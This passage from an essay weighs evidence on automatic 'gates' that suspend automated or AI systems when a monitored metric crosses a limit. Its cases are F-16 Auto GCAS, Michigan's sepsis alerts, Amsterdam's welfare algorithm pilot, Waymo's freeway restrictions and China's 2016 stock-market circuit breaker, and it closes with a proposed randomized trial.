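The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) keeps pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Pilots do this when they pass out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The system entered service in late 2014.

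Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how it works:

1. The software reads the aircraft's position and motion from the existing navigation equipment, without any extra sensors.
2. It scans a digital terrain map around the predicted flight path and reduces it to a profile, the highest ground at each distance ahead.
3. It simulates the recovery that the aircraft would fly if it started now. This consists of a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a pull at five times the force of gravity, and a climb. The simulation accounts for the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust.
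4. If the simulated recovery only just clears the terrain, after allowing for errors in the map and the navigation, the autopilot takes control and flies it. The pilot then gets control back.

This follows the same logic as the rover in the Simplex design, which brakes while braking can still work. The recovery starts at the last moment, so the pilot can fly low and steeply without interruption. Skoog's test team measured the margin as the number of seconds between the start of the recovery and the point when it would have been too late. They began with at least four seconds and worked down to no less than 1.5.

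The system's first design priority was to do no harm, its second was not to impede the pilot's mission, and its third was to prevent collisions. Because of the first priority, it takes over only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. In the terms used for other gates, it fails open. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the system not activating unnecessarily and partly on its recoveries resembling what a pilot would do. A pilot can also override the system.

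The best-documented save happened over Arizona in May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues report that a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. Only a conscious pilot could have acted on these warnings, but the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) needed no pilot input and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

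The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 (AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). An earlier AFRL article counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The counts probably differ because the pages were last updated at different times.

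The F-16 saves are convincing even without a control group, because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground would crash without intervention. But a count of saves omits any crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary recoveries. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but it is not a neutral judge because it invented the system.

### Why the result carries over only partly

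Auto GCAS measures position, speed and the height of the ground directly, with errors that engineers can estimate. A gate on a hospital or welfare model would lack these advantages. A hospital, for example, has to estimate its model's false negative rate from a few dozen confirmed cases, some of which arrive late.

The fallback is also a single manoeuvre that engineers had tested extensively. According to Skoog, the research programme behind the system lasted 22 years and included more than 2,500 automatic recoveries flown with over 40 evaluation pilots. A hospital would rarely know its fallback nearly as well. But the long testing also delayed the system's use, and Skoog counted seven crashes, with five deaths, that the system could have prevented since the project began.

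After an activation, investigators can extend the recorded flight path and immediately see whether the aircraft would have hit the ground, but no similar check is possible when a sepsis alert leads to treatment.

Finally, Auto GCAS overrules a human pilot and doesn't contain or supervise a learned model. The ground and the laws of motion don't change, so the Air Force doesn't have to keep re-estimating what counts as normal. The F-16 record is still quite good evidence that such a gate can work for a drone or a robot with a learned controller, but it is much weaker evidence for a gate on decisions about people.

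Even moving ground collision avoidance from fighters to light aircraft led to needless activations. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, evaluated a version that NASA designed for small civilian aircraft. The system protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated situations. But when the researchers replayed it on recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have activated needlessly on over 30% of them, especially near airports, where pilots approach the ground on purpose. Triggers included practice emergency landings and touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft lands and immediately takes off again.

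A pilot whose aircraft pulled up unprompted on one flight in three would soon switch the system off and lose its protection. The protection rate alone would have hidden this problem and made this version look ready for use. Hook and colleagues recommend further tuning.

### Nurses and the sepsis alerts at Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model because nurses reported that there were too many. The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. As with a runtime gate, the hospital stopped the alerts because of a problem seen in live use, but it acted on complaints, and nobody had set a limit on complaints that would trigger a pause.

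Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and at hospitals in three other health systems. They treated a score of 6 or more as an alert and allowed at most one alert per patient per day. Their weekly figures make it possible to check whether a simple gate would have been faster than the nurses:

| Week beginning, in days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients alerted each day |
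|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine weeks up to day 0 | 10,153 | 921 | 9.1% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

A three-sigma chart signals when a figure is more than three standard deviations above its normal level. For a normal rate $p$ and $n$ patients, the limit is

$$p + 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

These results are a recalculation from the published table and don't appear in the study. For all 24 hospitals together, the limit is about 10.0%, and the rate passed it in the week beginning on day 7. For one hospital with 500 patients, the limit is about 12.9%. If its rate had matched the average, it would have passed the limit a week later, at 15.2%.

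A weekly figure is complete only when the week ends, so the chart for all the hospitals would have signalled around day 14 and the chart for the single hospital around day 21. Michigan paused its alerts between day 21 and day 28, so a weekly chart in one hospital would have signalled at most a week before the pause. For a hospital with 100 patients, the limit would be 17.7% and the signal would come around day 28, no earlier than the nurses.

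Daily checks would help. If the average rate climbed steadily, it passed 12.9% at about day 14, one to two weeks before the pause. In theory, a daily chart with this limit would raise a false alarm about once every two years.

That figure assumes that patients set off alerts independently, but patients stay for several days and tend to arrive in waves. Over the nine baseline weeks, the rate for all the hospitals varied about one and a half times as much as the formula implies. A limit that allowed for this would be about 10.3%, and the week beginning on day 7 would still have exceeded it. With the original limit, though, a weekly chart would raise a false alarm about once a year instead of once every 14 years.

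The early signal also had a fairly innocent cause. In the week beginning on day 7, the hospitals produced slightly fewer alerts than usual, but the alert rate rose because they had sent home or turned away many of their other patients. A chart of the number of alerts, which is closer to what the nurses were complaining about, would have signalled a week later.

Emptier wards can't fully explain the higher alert rate in the later weeks. Between the week beginning on day −21 and the one beginning on day 21, the number of patients fell by 35%, while alerts rose by 43%. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the rate only from 9.4% to 14.4%. The rest of the rise, to 20.5%, must have come from patients who were sicker or whom the model scored as sicker.

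Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell whether the hospital was right to pause it. The extra alerts may have correctly identified very ill people. But the study points out that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and that response might not suit patients with COVID-19. If the alerts were accurate but unhelpful, a gate on accuracy would have let the model keep running while nurses struggled with the workload.

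### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam built an algorithm called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation, and tested it on real applications in 2023. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, it used 15 data points and learned from past cases, and an employee checked its results. The city planned to decide after the pilot whether this was a better way of working.

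The city had taken unusual care over fairness. It analysed the algorithm for bias before the pilot results came in. It also consulted the Participatieraad, a council that represents welfare recipients, which identified specific variables that could lead to discrimination. The developers made changes before the launch. By contrast, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

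There are conflicting accounts of how the pilot ended. The developers had corrected the bias they found in testing, but press reports described new bias in the live results, this time against Dutch applicants and women. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, instead describes the results as positive on the chosen metrics and attributes the end of the project to the city council, whose concerns resembled the Participatieraad's. According to the Pulitzer Center, the consultant who managed the pilot also believed that promising early results had vindicated the approach. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, treat the project as a failure that shows how hard it is to develop fair algorithms.

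If the press reports are right, live measurement revealed a problem that testing had missed, which is a good argument for collecting fairness data during use. It isn't evidence for an automatic gate, because the city reviewed the results at the end of a planned trial. If the research platform is right, a gate on the chosen metrics would not have stopped the system. The council's concerns included the use of personal data, which would not trigger a gate based on error rates, whatever the limit.

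### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, closed and reopened its freeway service more than once in 2026. Its own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times |
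| April 20 | A company safety committee begins to review the events, and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| June 16 | Waymo starts installing new software |
| June 25 | Freeway driving starts to resume |

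The May response took one day. The label for this kind of failure is available immediately, because anyone who sees a car among the cones knows it has made a mistake. The committee also restricted the cars only where they were failing.

The reopening did not go as well. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The department cited the incursions into construction zones, the corrective actions in May, and a car that appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then withdrew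 from freeways in all its markets.

The state acted quickly after the last incidents. In one of them, three cars entered a closure on Route 101. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates it to November 5, while KQED's account points to the following week, so the order followed within about six days. But the first of the eight earlier incidents had happened up to six weeks before the order.

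A written limit might have shortened that delay. Suppose the June reopening had come with a rule to close the freeway service again after three incursions in 30 days (an invented limit). If the eight incidents were evenly spaced, the third happened around October 11. In that case, the gate would have closed a month before the state's order, and eight of the eleven incidents would not have happened. A real limit would also have to account for how many construction zones the cars pass, which the recall filings don't include.

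The filing for the June fix describes what the new software does, such as slowing down when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. It doesn't give a performance level the software had to reach before the cars returned to the freeway. The October incidents may have had different causes from the May ones, but a reopening test with a stated standard would at least have shown what Waymo believed it had fixed. California will now keep its restriction in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action to the department.

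Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn incidents led to a collision or an injury, so we can't judge the restrictions by a drop in injuries. The restrictions could even do harm if passengers switch to a worse driver. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But that average covers all kinds of driving, so it is weak evidence about the risk to a construction crew. Restricting driving on one type of road seems a reasonable response to a fault that occurs there.

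Two other Waymo recalls show both ways of handling a fault before a repair is ready. In the first, Waymo's field monitoring identified a car that had slowed for a school bus in September 2025 and then driven on before the bus retracted its stop arm. The recall covers software up to a release on November 5, more than six weeks later (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). In the second, which concerned flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather-related limits on driving while it was still developing a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). The tighter limits are more like a gate because they changed what the cars were allowed to do before Waymo had solved the underlying problem.

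### A gate that may have sped up a crash

Stock exchanges have used automatic gates for decades. These gates, called circuit breakers, halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to think. In January 2016, China introduced one for its whole stock market. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading halted for 15 minutes. A 7% move halted it for the rest of the day.

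The index reached both limits on January 4, the first trading day under the rule. On January 7, it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed after the halt, the decline reached 7% within a minute or two, and the market closed for the day before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, and said its negative effects had outweighed the positive ones.

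The suspected cause is the "magnet effect". An investor who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts, and that selling pushes prices closer to the limit. Subrahmanyam gave an early theoretical account in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), where traders make prices more volatile by trading earlier. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues find that volatility in their model rises sharply as prices approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely. The breaker in their model can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they trade.

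Evidence from real markets is mixed. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues found that share prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated towards their upper daily limits, but they found only weak evidence of the same effect at the lower limits. In *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), Abad and Pascual found no such effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction rather than a long halt, so sellers had less reason to hurry.

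The circuit breaker also cannot explain all of China's losses. Investors were already worried about the economy and the currency, and the Shanghai Composite index lost roughly another 12% between January 7 and the end of the month, when no circuit breaker was in force. The rule probably made the first week worse, but nobody can say by how much.

The Chinese rule had two flaws that a hospital could repeat. Its warning and stop limits were only two percentage points apart, although the market had often moved by several points in a day during 2015. American exchanges halt trading at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, the S&P 500 reached the first limit on four days and never reached the second. The Chinese rule also reopened the market after a fixed time, whether or not anything had changed.

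The magnet effect should be less of a problem for most AI systems. A sepsis model being close to suspension doesn't make patients harder to diagnose. But the staff who depend on a system may react to its gate. Police officers who expected a stricter cut-off next week could run more searches this week, and doctors who like a model could stop recording its mistakes. A metric that relies on voluntary reports is the most vulnerable to this, because people can keep the gate open by not filing them.

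### The missing comparison

None of the AI cases above involved software closing a gate because a metric crossed a preset limit. The two gates that did work this way monitored pilots and stock markets. The case for automatic gates on decisions about people therefore rests mostly on calculations, simulations and replays of past data. Companies and hospitals may well have suspended models automatically without telling anyone, since they have little reason to publish a closure that goes smoothly.

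A randomized trial could supply better evidence. Every model would have a gate, but in a randomly chosen half, the gate would only record when it would have closed. If 40 models each had one real failure a year and the gates used the earlier CUSUM limit of 4, a one-year trial would produce about 20 real failures and 50 false alarms in each half. That should be enough to compare how long failures last and to measure the harm from false closures, but probably not to detect a difference in deaths.

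The silent half raises an ethical problem because somebody would have evidence that a model was failing patients. An independent committee could watch the silent alarms and intervene when the likely harm was serious, though this would make the two halves more alike. Alternatively, hospitals could switch on their gates on randomly assigned dates, and each hospital would serve as a comparison until its gate was on.

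Hospitals that already run gates could contribute evidence without a trial by publishing every closure, including false alarms. Each record would give the trigger, the time since the failure began, the fallback's error rate and whether the alarm was real. If hospitals published only the successes, as the Air Force does with its saves, readers couldn't tell a good gate from one that often closes needlessly.
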